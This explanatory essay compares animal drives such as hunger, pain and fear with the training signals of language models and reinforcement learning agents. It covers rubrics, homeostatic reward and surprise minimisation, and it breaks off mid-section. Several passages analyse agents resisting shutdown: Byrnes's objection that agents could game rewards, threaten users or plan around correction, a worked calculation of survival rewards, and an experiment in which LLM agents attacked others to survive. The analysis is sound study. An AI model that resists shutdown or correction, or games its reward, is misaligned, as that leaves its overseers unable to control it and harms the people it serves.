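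With a checker, a program can turn a small supply of human examples into a much larger one. AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind, started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

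A checker of this sort cannot judge a letter of condolence. Developers can instead ask another language model to grade the answer against written criteria. These may be general principles that apply to every prompt, as in Anthropic's method of constitutional AI, or a rubric for one prompt. A simple rubric gives each criterion i a weight wᵢ, and the grading model sets cᵢ to 1 if the answer meets it and to 0 if it doesn't:

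r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

For a question about chest pain, the rubric might give a weight of 3 to naming the warning signs, 2 to saying when to call an ambulance and 1 to plain language. An answer that names the signs in plain language but doesn't say when to call an ambulance scores 4/6, or about 0.67. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reviews this approach. Lambert reports that language models used as judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests of judging, but are cheaper to set up and widely used in training.

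Written criteria also avoid the grounding problem. Genes cannot refer to a concept like contempt, but a developer can write that the answer should not be condescending, because the grading model has already learned from text roughly what that means.

### How innate drives differ

| | Innate drives | Training objectives for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the reward | Natural selection, through inherited circuits | Engineers, people who compare answers, and writers of tests and criteria |
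| How many signals | Many at once, such as hunger, pain and loneliness | Usually one score per answer, though the rule behind it can vary with the prompt |
| Does it depend on the agent's internal state? | Often, as when hunger makes food more rewarding | Not on any bodily need, since there is none |
| Does it satiate? | Hunger and thirst do, pain does not | No |
| When it arrives | Usually within moments of the event | At every token in pretraining, and usually after a complete answer later on |
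| Does it act during use? | Yes, because animals learn while they live | Normally only in training |
| What failure costs the agent | Hunger, injury or death | An adjustment to its connections |

Satiety lowers the reward an animal gets from food. A rat gets less out of its tenth pellet than its first, and eventually goes off to do something else. A language model's reward for a correct proof is still 1 after a thousand correct proofs. The model does stop learning from a problem it always solves, since every attempt then equals the average, but the reward itself doesn't fall. The monkeys in the dopamine experiments similarly had little left to learn once they fully expected their juice, but the juice was still a reward to them. The drift penalty does depend on the model's own state, in a sense, but it measures how far the model's behavior has moved rather than any need.

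Developers normally stop changing a model's connections after training. A user's irritation can still affect the rest of the conversation, because the user's messages are part of the model's input, but it doesn't change the connections. Reward models can also be used after training. In best-of-N sampling, the system generates many answers to a question and uses the reward model's scores to choose which one to show the user, without changing the model that wrote them.

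The last row of the table partly explains the others. AlphaProof could make an enormous number of failed proof attempts because none of them harmed it. A mouse cannot learn about diving birds through repeated failure, because one failure could kill it. An agent that risks no harm therefore has less use for fear, or for any other reward signal that comes before the damage.

### Has AI neglected its training signals?

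Marblestone argues in Asterisk that AI researchers have largely mastered network design and learning rules, but have barely explored what to train networks on. He told Patel that AI researchers prefer mathematically simple objectives, whereas evolution may have built many, each for a particular part of the brain and stage of development, which together would form a curriculum. One example in Asterisk is a 2012 model of infant vision by Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman, in which two crude signals, supplied early, would save a great deal of later learning. The infant uses an inborn ability to detect when one thing sets another in motion to learn what hands look like. With an inborn face detector as well, the infant can learn to tell where someone is looking, because people tend to look toward their hands. Knowing where adults look then helps with imitation.

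The opposing view is known as the bitter lesson, after a short essay Richard Sutton published in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton argued that researchers keep trying to build their own insights into programs, and that general methods with more computing power keep outperforming these programs. A carefully designed set of drives looks like the sort of insight he meant. Language models seemed to confirm the lesson, because their basic design owes little to the brain and they improved steadily as developers used more data and computing power to train them on the same simple objective.

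As of late 2026, language models can write working software and prove new theorems, although nothing in the training that Lambert describes resembles hunger, fear or affection. This is strong evidence that simple objectives can produce advanced abilities.

Yet training objectives have become less simple. A developer who combines text prediction with a reward model, thousands of automatic tests and a separate rubric for each prompt partly achieves the variety that Marblestone recommends. Models also seem to improve as the training signal gets better. According to Lambert, training on automatic tests improves models in the fields where such tests exist. We would expect this if training signals matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that the missing signals are the ones animals have, since better rubrics might work just as well.

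Marblestone has a stronger case on efficiency. A person who heard 20,000 words a day for twenty years would hear about 150 million, and Llama 3 learned from tens of thousands of times as much text. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since people also learn by seeing and touching things, and a model covers more subjects than any person. But the gap is wide enough that inherited signals could explain part of it even if other causes, such as a better learning algorithm in the brain, also contribute. Marblestone says nobody knows which explanation is right.

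Byrnes goes further and thinks that language models will not become generally intelligent. In late 2025 he pointed out that people can found and run companies and language models can't, and that a person learns to drive in about 30 hours, with a brain that evolved long before cars, whereas self-driving cars took teams of experts many years to develop. Some of the support for his claim has since weakened, because language models now work as agents that carry out substantial programming and research tasks on their own.

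Now that language models can do this, it is hard to maintain that they only rearrange what people have written. A narrower version of the claim survives, because the models are still weak at long projects and continual learning. Running a company takes years, far longer than a programming task. Byrnes's driving example is about learning something new on the job, which a model with fixed connections can do only within the text it is currently processing. Whether these weaknesses amount to a lack of general intelligence depends on the definition. For the argument about drives, that question matters less than the fact that animals rely on their inborn rewards every day in both areas.

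### Rewards from effects on the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a source of reward other than human ratings, because people rate a model's answers before anyone has acted on them. For example, an expert reads a health assistant's advice and decides whether it sounds right. In reinforcement learning terms, her judgment is something like a value, an estimate of what will follow, but the training algorithm treats it as the reward. The agent therefore cannot discover good strategies that experts underrate. Silver and Sutton compare this to training a model on the thought of earlier centuries. Without contact with the world, the model would go on explaining physics in terms of spirits or gods.

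One proposal is to train agents with grounded rewards, which come from measured consequences. A cooking assistant would learn from whether people enjoyed the cake rather than whether an expert liked the recipe. Other possible signals include exam results, profits, energy use, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a new material. Agents would also learn continually, over months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.

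Silver and Sutton raise the possibility that a single such signal, in a rich enough world, could produce broad intelligence. But an assistant has to serve many different wishes, so they suggest a reward function that adapts to the user. It would be a network that takes in the agent's dealings with the user and the world and puts out a number. In a simplified form, the reward for someone who wants to get fit might be

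r = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate

If the user complains of exhaustion, the system lowers the weight w₂. The agent learns continuously from the measurements, and the system uses the user's occasional complaints or thanks to correct the weights, so a little human judgment could guide much of the agent's independent learning.

Rewards like these are closer to innate drives than a rater's opinion is, because they depend on what happened. They would also act throughout the agent's working life. An important difference is that the agent would have something like a drive to regulate someone else's heart rate, and if it neglected that person's body, it would lose only reward.

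AI's progress in mathematics doesn't settle whether Silver and Sutton are right about the limits of human data. They wrote that imitating people was unlikely to produce superhuman ability in important fields, but they count AlphaProof's use of a proof checker as an early case of learning from experience. Models that first imitate human text and then learn from checks fit this view about as well as they fit Sutton's earlier one. A proof checker is also an unusually convenient source of feedback because it responds quickly and can run as often as needed. Carbon dioxide levels take years to respond, so an agent that relies on them will learn slowly. Silver and Sutton acknowledge the delay and see some benefit in it, since it would naturally limit how fast AI could improve itself.

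### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that the most powerful future systems will learn mainly by reinforcement, but he denies that their plan would make those systems do what users want. An agent rewarded for its user's fitness could do well by forcing the user to exercise all day, or by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker. If the reward depends on a Spanish exam five years away, the agent has reason to gather money and influence in the meantime, and perhaps to bribe the examiner. Letting users adjust the reward's weights doesn't help, he argues, if every setting rewards something dangerous, and he calls the space of settings "a 100-dimensional snake pit". If the user's approval counts toward the reward, the agent can get it by threatening the user.

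Silver and Sutton suggest that people would show distress long before an agent told to make paperclips had used up the Earth's resources, and that the reward function could change in response, much as people revise the goals they set for each other. They concede that this guarantees nothing. Byrnes accepts that developers can correct today's agents by watching for bad behavior and editing the reward. He expects this method to fail once an agent can foresee the correction, because the agent would then plan around being switched off or edited as it would any other obstacle.

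Byrnes's examples show that each signal he considers has a harmful way to score well, but not that a trained agent would find it and want it. On that question, he replies that Silver and Sutton are asking for agents that discover effective strategies people would never think of, and that he sees no way to get only the harmless ones. Shorter-term goals would reduce the danger, because an agent whose goals cover only the next hour has little reason to seize resources, but it would be useless for the long projects Silver and Sutton have in mind. The objection is therefore strongest against agents that plan far ahead, and much weaker against a program that searches for proofs.

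Byrnes does not extend the argument to language models as they were in 2025. He thought their apparent kindness was some evidence of real good behavior, because they had absorbed it from people, most of whom have social drives. An agent that learned only from step counts and exam results would have no social drives and would not have learned to imitate people who do. He adds in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that the reward functions of such agents will be written in computer code, not natural language, so nobody could simply tell the agents to be considerate. A language model inside the reward function could grade the agent against written principles, but Byrnes thinks the agent would still cheat, in a different way. He offers to find the flaw in any specific design but has no general proof that every design has one. He made much the same complaint about AI researcher Yann LeCun's earlier proposal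 for agents with built-in objectives.

The more of a language model's behavior comes from reinforcement, the less reassuring its origin in human text is. Byrnes saw small but growing signs of callous behavior in the models of early 2025 that had learned to reason through reinforcement. David Silver has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build agents without any human text. Its investor Sequoia Capital writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the agents will have no pretraining and will learn purely from an environment.

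## Can staying alive serve as a reward?

The simplest reward for survival is −1 when the agent dies and 0 at every other moment. An animal could not learn from this reward, because it dies only once and makes no choices afterward. Designers can restart a simulated agent after each death, but the agent gets no guidance before the first one, and afterward it still has to work out which of its many earlier actions was the mistake. Training a physical robot this way would also destroy a robot with each death.

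Marblestone's answer for animals was that evolution rewards things that lead to survival, such as food and warmth. Homeostatic reinforcement learning expresses this idea mathematically. Keramati and Gutkin's *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) proposed computing reward from the state of the body. Their *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014) developed the theory further and compared it with animal experiments.

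### Reward as relief from need

The theory describes the body as a list of quantities, such as water, blood sugar and temperature, each with its own setpoint. A drive function, D, measures how far the body as a whole is from its setpoints. The reward for an event is the amount by which D falls:

r = D(now) − D(next)

Suppose an animal needs only food and water, both setpoints are 100, and D is the ordinary straight-line distance:

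D = √((100 − food)² + (100 − water)²)

The animal starts with 60 units of food and 90 of water, and eats three helpings of 20 units each.

| Helping | Food and water before | D before | Food and water after | D after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60, 90 | 41.23 | 80, 90 | 22.36 | 18.87 |
| Second | 80, 90 | 22.36 | 100, 90 | 10.00 | 12.36 |
| Third | 100, 90 | 10.00 | 120, 90 | 22.36 | −12.36 |

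The third helping is a punishment because it takes the animal past the setpoint. Thirst also makes food less rewarding. If the animal had started 40 units short of water instead of 10, the first helping would have yielded only 11.8. Keramati and Gutkin connect this with findings that unrelated needs interfere with each other. Hunger suppresses sexual behavior, for example, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

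The formula also makes the animal cautious. From the same starting point, a guaranteed 20 units of food gives a reward of 18.9. A coin flip between 40 units and nothing gives the same amount of food on average, but the reward is either 31.2 or 0, which averages 15.6.

The general drive function has two adjustable exponents:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the current level of the first quantity and h₁* is its setpoint. Setting n = m = 2 gives straight-line distance, but then an animal with all the water it needed would get a reward of 20 from every 20 units of food up to the setpoint, however hungry it was. To make food more rewarding to a hungrier animal in every case, the 2014 paper requires n > m > 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the shortfall, so an animal that is 40 units short gets a reward of 1,200 from the first 20 units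 of food and 400 from the next 20. Requiring m > 1 makes thirst reduce the reward from food. The 2011 paper prints the condition as m > n > 2, but the 2014 version is correct, because the earlier order would make food less rewarding as hunger grew.

An agent with this reward has to take its own needs into account when it estimates values, since the same tree is worth more when the agent is hungry. This is a problem for habits, which store an action's value but not the need it serves. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain makes a rough correction by multiplying all habitual values by the ratio of the new drive to the old one. If hunger doubles the drive, the animal should work harder at every habit, even one that only ever produced water. Some psychologists had already argued that hunger energizes habits indiscriminately.

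### More reward means less deviation

An agent that collects as much of this reward as possible also keeps its body as stable as possible. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. The discounted return is then

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each later drive appears twice, first with a minus sign and then with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting these terms gives

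G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so as long as γ is less than 1, it can increase G only by reducing the sum in the second parentheses, the discounted total of all future deviations.

Suppose an agent has one need, starts at a drive of 40, and has a discount factor of 0.9. If its drive falls to 20 and then to 0, its return is 38. If it waits one step before doing the same, its return is 34.2. If its drive first rises to 80 and then falls through 40 to 0, its return is 28.4. Without discounting, the return would be 40 in all three cases, because the agent regains every loss when it recovers. It would therefore have no reason to avoid near-starvation, as long as it recovered in the end. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why animals discount the future. The explanation depends on defining reward as a change in drive, though. An agent that lost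 points equal to its current drive at every step would have a reason to recover quickly even without discounting.

The formula also determines how death affects the agent's total reward, without a separate penalty for dying. If the rewards stop when the agent dies, the terms no longer cancel at the end, and the last drive counts in full. An agent that dies at a given distance from the setpoint therefore gets the same total reward as one that stays at that distance forever.

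An agent could still learn to avoid dying if dangerous states lie beyond merely unpleasant ones. In a simulation from the 2014 paper, the body's state was a single number with a setpoint of 0. An agent started at 30 and could move one unit up or down on each trial. At first it chose at random, so a long run in one direction was unlikely. Whenever it returned to a state, it had already learned that moving further from 0 there was punishing. After a million trials it had never gone beyond 40. Among 100,000 agents run for 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61.

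This works because the punishment grows gradually, so mild hunger serves as a warning of starvation. It would not protect an agent from a cliff edge, or from a poison that has no effect until it kills. Mammals seem to need inborn reactions to such dangers, such as a mouse's flight from an expanding dark shape. Some of the simulated agents would also have died if the fatal limit had been 50.

### Rats, alcohol and water

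Clark Hull proposed in the 1940s that animals act to reduce their drives. One objection was that animals often act before they have any need. For example, alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, but rats can learn to warm up in advance. Mansfield and Cunningham injected rats with alcohol every day after a distinctive cue, and over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal.

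A rat with a normal temperature has no drive to reduce, so Hull's theory can't explain why it would warm up before it gets cold. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, warming up early causes a small deviation from normal temperature now but prevents a larger one later, so the total reward is higher. Simulated agents that could choose between warming up and doing nothing learned to warm up. Homeostatic reinforcement learning also predicts that an animal could learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals that cold is coming. A rival account, predictive homeostasis, allows only reflexes such as shivering.

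Another objection came from experiments that put food or water directly into the stomach. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for a drink, and the experimenter then disconnected it and provided a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and these animals used it until they had drunk enough. For the other group, it delivered the same amount into the stomach, and these animals never came to use it regularly, even though it would have relieved their thirst just as well.

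The reward therefore cannot be the actual fall in D. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the animal estimates the fall from taste and sensations in the mouth, which would also explain why dopamine neurons can respond to juice long before the body has absorbed it. But relying on estimates weakens the mathematical result, because maximizing reward then keeps the body stable only if the estimates are right on average, and they are wrong for a sweetener without calories. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews a 2022 experiment in which mice learned to prefer fluids that better relieved dehydration, which suggests that animals can correct such estimates.

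In peer reviews that eLife published with the 2014 paper, one reviewer objected that obesity and drug use clearly do not keep the body in balance. Keramati and Gutkin deal with very tasty food by adding a bonus T to the reward:

r = D(now) − D(next) + T

If D is the square of the shortfall, adding the bonus T has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/(2K), where K is the amount of nutrient in a helping. With T = 100 and K = 10, the animal behaves as if its setpoint were 5 units too high. The formula describes overeating well enough, but the bonus has nothing to do with bodily need, and a theory that can add such bonuses freely is hard to refute. The paper also concedes that it doesn't cover the rewards of novelty or company, and that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young.

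The physiological evidence gives the theory moderate support. Ghrelin, a hormone that rises with hunger, increases the activity of dopamine neurons, while leptin and insulin reduce it. Yoshida and colleagues cite several studies in which dopamine signals also vary with thirst. These findings show that information about the body's needs reaches the reward system, but not that the brain calculates a distance like D. A sharper test would give slightly hungry animals different amounts of food. The theory predicts that the reward will rise with the amount until the food takes the animal past its setpoint, and then fall. Models that multiply the amount of food by the level of hunger predict that the reward will keep rising.

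### Simulated bodies and robots

In the early simulations, the agent's body unrealistically changed only when the agent acted, so the agent could reach the setpoint once and then do nothing forever. To correct this, *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) has the body use up its resources all the time and makes tired agents rest. The agent isn't told how its body works and has to learn this from experience. A later version of the work, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024), puts the agent in a square world with two stationary resources, which stand for things like water and protein. In both papers, the agents learned to keep their needs in balance.

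Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, compared several ways to turn a drive into a reward and found that the difference in drive worked best. One alternative is to give the agent −D at every step. The equation for G shows that both versions favor the same behavior in an agent that lives forever, so any advantage has to come from easier learning or from what happens at death. A starving agent that receives −D at every step can end its negative rewards by dying, whereas with the difference in drive, dying gives it the same total reward as staying in the fatal state.

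Yoshida's group also found that agents can learn to control their limbs without any reward for movement. A hungry agent has to get to its food, so it learns to walk as a side effect of keeping its internal state in balance. In their review, Yoshida and colleagues report that the method has since worked with camera images as input and on a physical robot, but they give no performance figures for the robot. Yoshida (2025) points out that an agent's sense of its own body carries information about its reward, which a network with a suitable memory could use to keep adapting after training.

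Engineers can also use an internal need without making survival the goal. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), simulated vehicles search for a hidden target. As a vehicle's battery runs down, an added penalty discourages wasteful routes, but the task is still to find the target. The complete system learned faster and more safely than standard methods. It also included learned warning cues and a planner, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the battery signal contributed.

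On the whole, these studies show that a homeostatic reward can produce sensible foraging in small worlds. The designers chose the agents' few needs and their setpoints, whereas in animals both evolved. None of the studies shows that such an agent acquires broad abilities, which language models have acquired without bodily needs.

### Machines with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, want to go further than adding a need to a program. They observe that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. In their view, a machine in an unpredictable world should have its own overarching goal of preserving itself, which would give it a standard for judging situations its designers had not foreseen.

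Staying alive can serve as a reward only if the machine can come to harm. A rigid, sturdy robot has little to monitor, and according to *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* in Science News, it has no need for feelings, which signal that something requires repair. Man and Damasio therefore propose building robots from soft materials. They cite work on electronic skin that detects and locates damage, and on self-repairing circuits. Deep learning would connect the signals from these materials with what the robot sees and hears.

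*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which studies agents that share each other's needs, describes vulnerability in this sense as a loop in which "it gets harder to take care of oneself as one falls apart". A robot with a damaged leg, for instance, would take longer to reach its charger, and a low battery would then slow it further. A program that receives a penalty for damage but keeps all its abilities lacks this loop.

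Man and Damasio predict that such machines would work better across a range of environments and would have something equivalent to feelings. Their paper is a proposal and reports no robot trials. The prediction about performance is plausible for machines that have to operate for years without repair, since a robot that protects its joints will last longer. But an engineer could get much of the same benefit by rewarding the robot for avoiding damage, without making self-preservation its highest goal. The argument for making it the highest goal is that the machine would then care about what it does. That is hard to test, and it is also a safety concern, because a machine that cares about its own survival might resist being switched off.

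### Avoiding surprise

Survival also has a description that doesn't mention food or injury. A living thing stays within a narrow range of states, while a dead one drifts out of it. Perhaps, then, an agent could learn to survive by keeping its situation predictable. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, tested this idea with the reward

r = log p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that the agent assigns to its new state, given the states it has seen so far in the episode. A familiar state with a probability of 0.5 yields −0.69, and a strange one with a probability of 0.01 yields −4.61. These are the same numbers as the losses in language-model pretraining, with the sign reversed. The difference is that a language model can only adjust its predictions to fit the text, whereas this agent can also change its surroundings to fit its predictions.

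An agent rewarded for reaching familiar states learned to play Tetris almost perfectly without receiving any points. It did as well as an agent trained with a reward of −1 for dying. Keeping the board orderly earned it more reward because an orderly board looks much the same from one moment to the next, while a board that fills up keeps changing. With the same kind of reward, an agent learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and a simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff. Agents rewarded for novelty did badly in the same tests. In Tetris they built ever more varied piles of blocks, and the humanoid jumped off the cliff.

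Berseth and colleagues chose these worlds because things go wrong in them unless the agent acts. They used entropy to measure how varied the agents' experiences were. In Tetris, surprise minimization lowered entropy by 11.9 compared with random play, while novelty seeking raised it by 1.5. In Berzerk, an older arcade game that changes less on its own, surprise minimization lowered it by 2.9 and novelty seeking raised it by 17.2. The team expected surprise minimization to do poorly in most games like Berzerk, because an agent can avoid surprise in them without learning anything difficult.

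If animals try to avoid surprise, as Friston's theory of active inference holds, they should look for a dark, unchanging room and stay there. Critics call this the dark-room problem. The usual reply is that an animal born expecting to be well fed will find the room more surprising as it gets hungrier. Keramati and Gutkin make the link between surprise and bodily need exact by assuming that the probability of finding an animal in a bodily state H is proportional to e^(−D(H)), where D grows with distance from the setpoint. Surprise, −log p, then equals D plus a constant, so avoiding surprise about the body means staying near the setpoint.

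This reply solves the problem for animals by restoring the setpoints. The agents of Berseth and colleagues learned their expectations afresh in each episode, so a featureless room would fully meet their objective. In one experiment, though, the team gave a humanoid some initial expectations by starting its model with eight recordings of walking. Together with a reward for walking, these expectations made it learn faster and fall less often. Another remedy is to change the environment. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) plans experiments with limited resources, in which an agent that kept up an idle routine would run out of energy.

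Berseth and colleagues suggest that a preference for the familiar might make agents safer by discouraging strange, unintended behavior. It could also make them less safe, because people are among the least predictable things in most homes and workplaces, and an agent with this reward would have a reason to restrict what people do.

### Would such an agent resist being switched off?

A homeostatic need has one clear advantage over an open-ended objective such as profit. Once the agent reaches its setpoint, consuming more brings no further reward, so the need itself gives it no reason to accumulate without limit. However, an agent that can foresee a shortage still has a reason to store supplies and guard them, and the ability to act before a need arises is one of the theory's main successes. How much the agent stores depends partly on its discount factor, γ. A shortage 50 steps away has a weight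 of about 0.005 if γ is 0.9, but about 0.95 if γ is 0.999.

A more serious problem is that rewarding survival gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If it expects to live indefinitely, its return is 100. If someone switches it off, its return from then on is 0. It therefore has a reason to prevent this by any means that reduces its return by less than 100. The reason persists because the expected return from staying alive is still 100 at every later step.

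Drive reduction gives a different result, because an agent at its setpoint has nothing left to gain. If γ is 0.9 and the agent's hunger grows by 10 before it eats its way back, the cycle yields −10 + 0.9 × 10, or −1, whereas being switched off yields 0. According to the formula, a well-fed agent would therefore do slightly better if someone switched it off, but a hungry agent can still earn reward by staying on and eating.

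A designer could easily undo this accidentally. If the agent's battery level is one of its needs, and the software records a switched-off agent as having an empty battery, then switching off counts as a large deviation, which the agent has a reason to avoid. A designer who wants a robot to preserve itself would want such a penalty. The calculation also covers only what the reward favors, and a trained agent may come to pursue something else.

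An agent that gets no reward for survival can still have a reason to avoid being switched off. A hospital robot rewarded only for delivering medicine can't deliver it if someone switches the robot off on the way, so staying on is a means to its goal. Steve Omohundro made this argument about AI systems in general in 2008. Safety researchers call the idea instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would have reasons to pursue the same means. It is also why Byrnes expects far-sighted agents to plan around being switched off.

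An agent that protects itself only to complete a task has no reason to do so once its survival stops helping the task. The hospital robot has a reason to sacrifice itself if that gets the medicine to the patient, and no reason to stay on after its last delivery. Rewarding a robot for its own survival adds a separate motive to avoid that sacrifice and to stay on even after the task is finished.

### Language models in a world of scarcity

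Language models could also acquire self-preserving behavior by imitating the people who wrote their training text. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight models in a simulated world, a grid of 30 by 30 squares, without instructing them to survive. An agent used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gained 50 from a square with food, and died if it ran out. The instructions also told each agent that it could share energy with others nearby, or kill them and take theirs.

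In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. The researchers ran it once with the standard instructions and once with an added sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In another test, they told agents to collect a treasure to the north, either along a safe path or across a poisoned area.

| Model | Attacked (%) | Attacked when told it was a game (%) | Shared (%) | Obeyed with a safe path (%) | Obeyed with poison (%) |
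|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

The sharing column refers to the standard instructions. Before one killing, the attacker messaged its neighbor, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

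Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have survival instincts and attribute them to the amount of human writing about staying alive. The attribution is plausible, but "instinct" is too strong a word for these results. Five of the eight models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave its energy away. The researchers also write that larger models are more aggressive, yet GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. The percentages are all close to multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. With so few trials, a gap as large as GPT-4o's between the standard and game versions would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time.

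The prompts could also have encouraged the behavior. They mentioned death and killing, displayed the agent's remaining energy, and included a request for its "thoughts and feelings" at every step. A model trained on many survival stories may simply be continuing this one in the usual way. Masumori and Ikegami argue that the attacks point to a genuine instinct because GPT-4o attacked less when told that the situation was a game. But if one sentence can prevent most of the attacks, the behavior seems to depend more on the kind of story than on a stable drive like hunger.

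The poison test has a different weakness, because it can't distinguish between self-preservation as an end and as a means. The instructions said that an agent that stepped on the poison would die soon, and a dead agent can't collect treasure. An agent that refused to enter might have been protecting itself, or it might have judged that the task was impossible. The three models that always obeyed got only about half as far north as they did on the safe path, so the poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. All eight models are also well behind the best ones of late 2026.

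Based on these results, Masumori and Ikegami also suggest that if agents need resources to keep running, society could supply those resources to the ones that cooperate, so that good behavior would help an agent survive. This might work while people control the supply, but an agent that cooperated only to get resources would have no reason to continue cooperating once it could get its own electricity.

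## Can feelings such as pain, fear and curiosity serve as rewards?

A designer can measure a need like hunger, for example as a battery level, but feelings have no obvious measure. They also differ in timing. A burn hurts as soon as it happens, fear of a hot stove comes beforehand, and a bad mood can outlast whatever caused it. Researchers who build feelings into artificial agents have therefore matched them with different parts of the learning algorithm, and only some of those parts are rewards.

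### Where a feeling could fit

Pain is the easiest of these feelings to compare to a reward. It comes with an injury and makes an animal less likely to repeat what it just did, so it works like a negative reward. *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* (Broekens, Jacobs and Jonker, 2015) matches fear and hope with the value function, V(s), because fear anticipates a loss and hope anticipates a gain. On this view, an agent is afraid when V(s) is negative and hopeful when it is positive. Joy and distress resemble the reward prediction error, δ.

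Suppose a robot falls 40 percent of the time when it crosses a patch of ice. A fall gives a reward of −20, so the value of being on the ice is −8. With γ set to 1, the error is 0 − (−8), or 8, if the robot reaches dry floor safely. In the theory, this error counts as joy, though a person would probably call it relief. If the robot falls, the error is −20 − (−8), or −12.

| Feeling | Matching quantity | When it changes |
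|---|---|---|
| Pain, pleasure | Reward, r | When something good or bad happens |
| Fear, hope | Value, V(s) | As soon as the agent can foresee the outcome |
| Distress, joy | Prediction error, δ | When events differ from expectations |
| Mood | Average of recent errors | Gradually, over many events |
| Preoccupation with one concern | Weights on competing goals | When one goal becomes urgent |

The distinction between reward and value has practical consequences. If a designer adds a penalty of 8 for stepping onto the ice, to imitate fear, the robot pays for the same danger twice. Crossing now costs 16 on average instead of 8, so the robot will take a detour that costs 10, although crossing was the better choice. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999. The designer chooses a function Φ (phi) that measures how safe each state is, and rewards only the change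 in it:

extra reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is −8 on the ice and 0 elsewhere, the robot loses 8 when it steps onto the ice and gets 8 back when it leaves. These terms cancel, much as they did in homeostatic reinforcement learning, so the best route stays the same, but the robot still receives an early warning.

Mood works on a longer timescale. A simple model treats it as the average of the last N prediction errors:

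mood = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N) / N

Such an average could be useful because surprises often have a common cause. If an animal finds more fruit than it expected on several trees in a row, spring has probably come, and the animal could raise its expectations of all the other trees without visiting them.

In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) use a related average to help people teach a robot. Teachers often misjudge a learner that keeps failing, and one observer of such a robot wrote that it was "not learning here at all". Hilpert's team averages the absolute sizes of the last five errors and calls the result insight. They tested it on a simulated cleaning robot that received 0.5 for removing a patch of dirt, −1 for breaking a vase and 1 for reaching the exit. Early on, insight peaked when the robot came across rewards. It later peaked nearer the start of each run and faded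 as the robot's behavior settled.

The absolute values make this a poor model of mood, however, because a run of disappointments looks the same as a run of successes. If the last five errors were 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, the unsigned average is 1, while the signed average is 0.2. The signal is meant for the teacher and has no effect on what the robot learns. The evaluation used only simulations, so we don't yet know whether teachers would understand it.

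### Driving with a borrowed pulse

The best-known attempt to use fear itself as a reward took the fear from people. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, asked four experienced drivers to steer a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes each, with a pulse sensor on one finger. When people are startled or anxious, their bodies divert blood away from the fingers and the pulse wave there shrinks. In one recording, a driver's pulse began to shrink before the car hit a wall. McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the size of the pulse from the view through the windshield, on a scale from 0 (most aroused) to 1 (calmest). They then trained a driving agent with the reward

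r = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse

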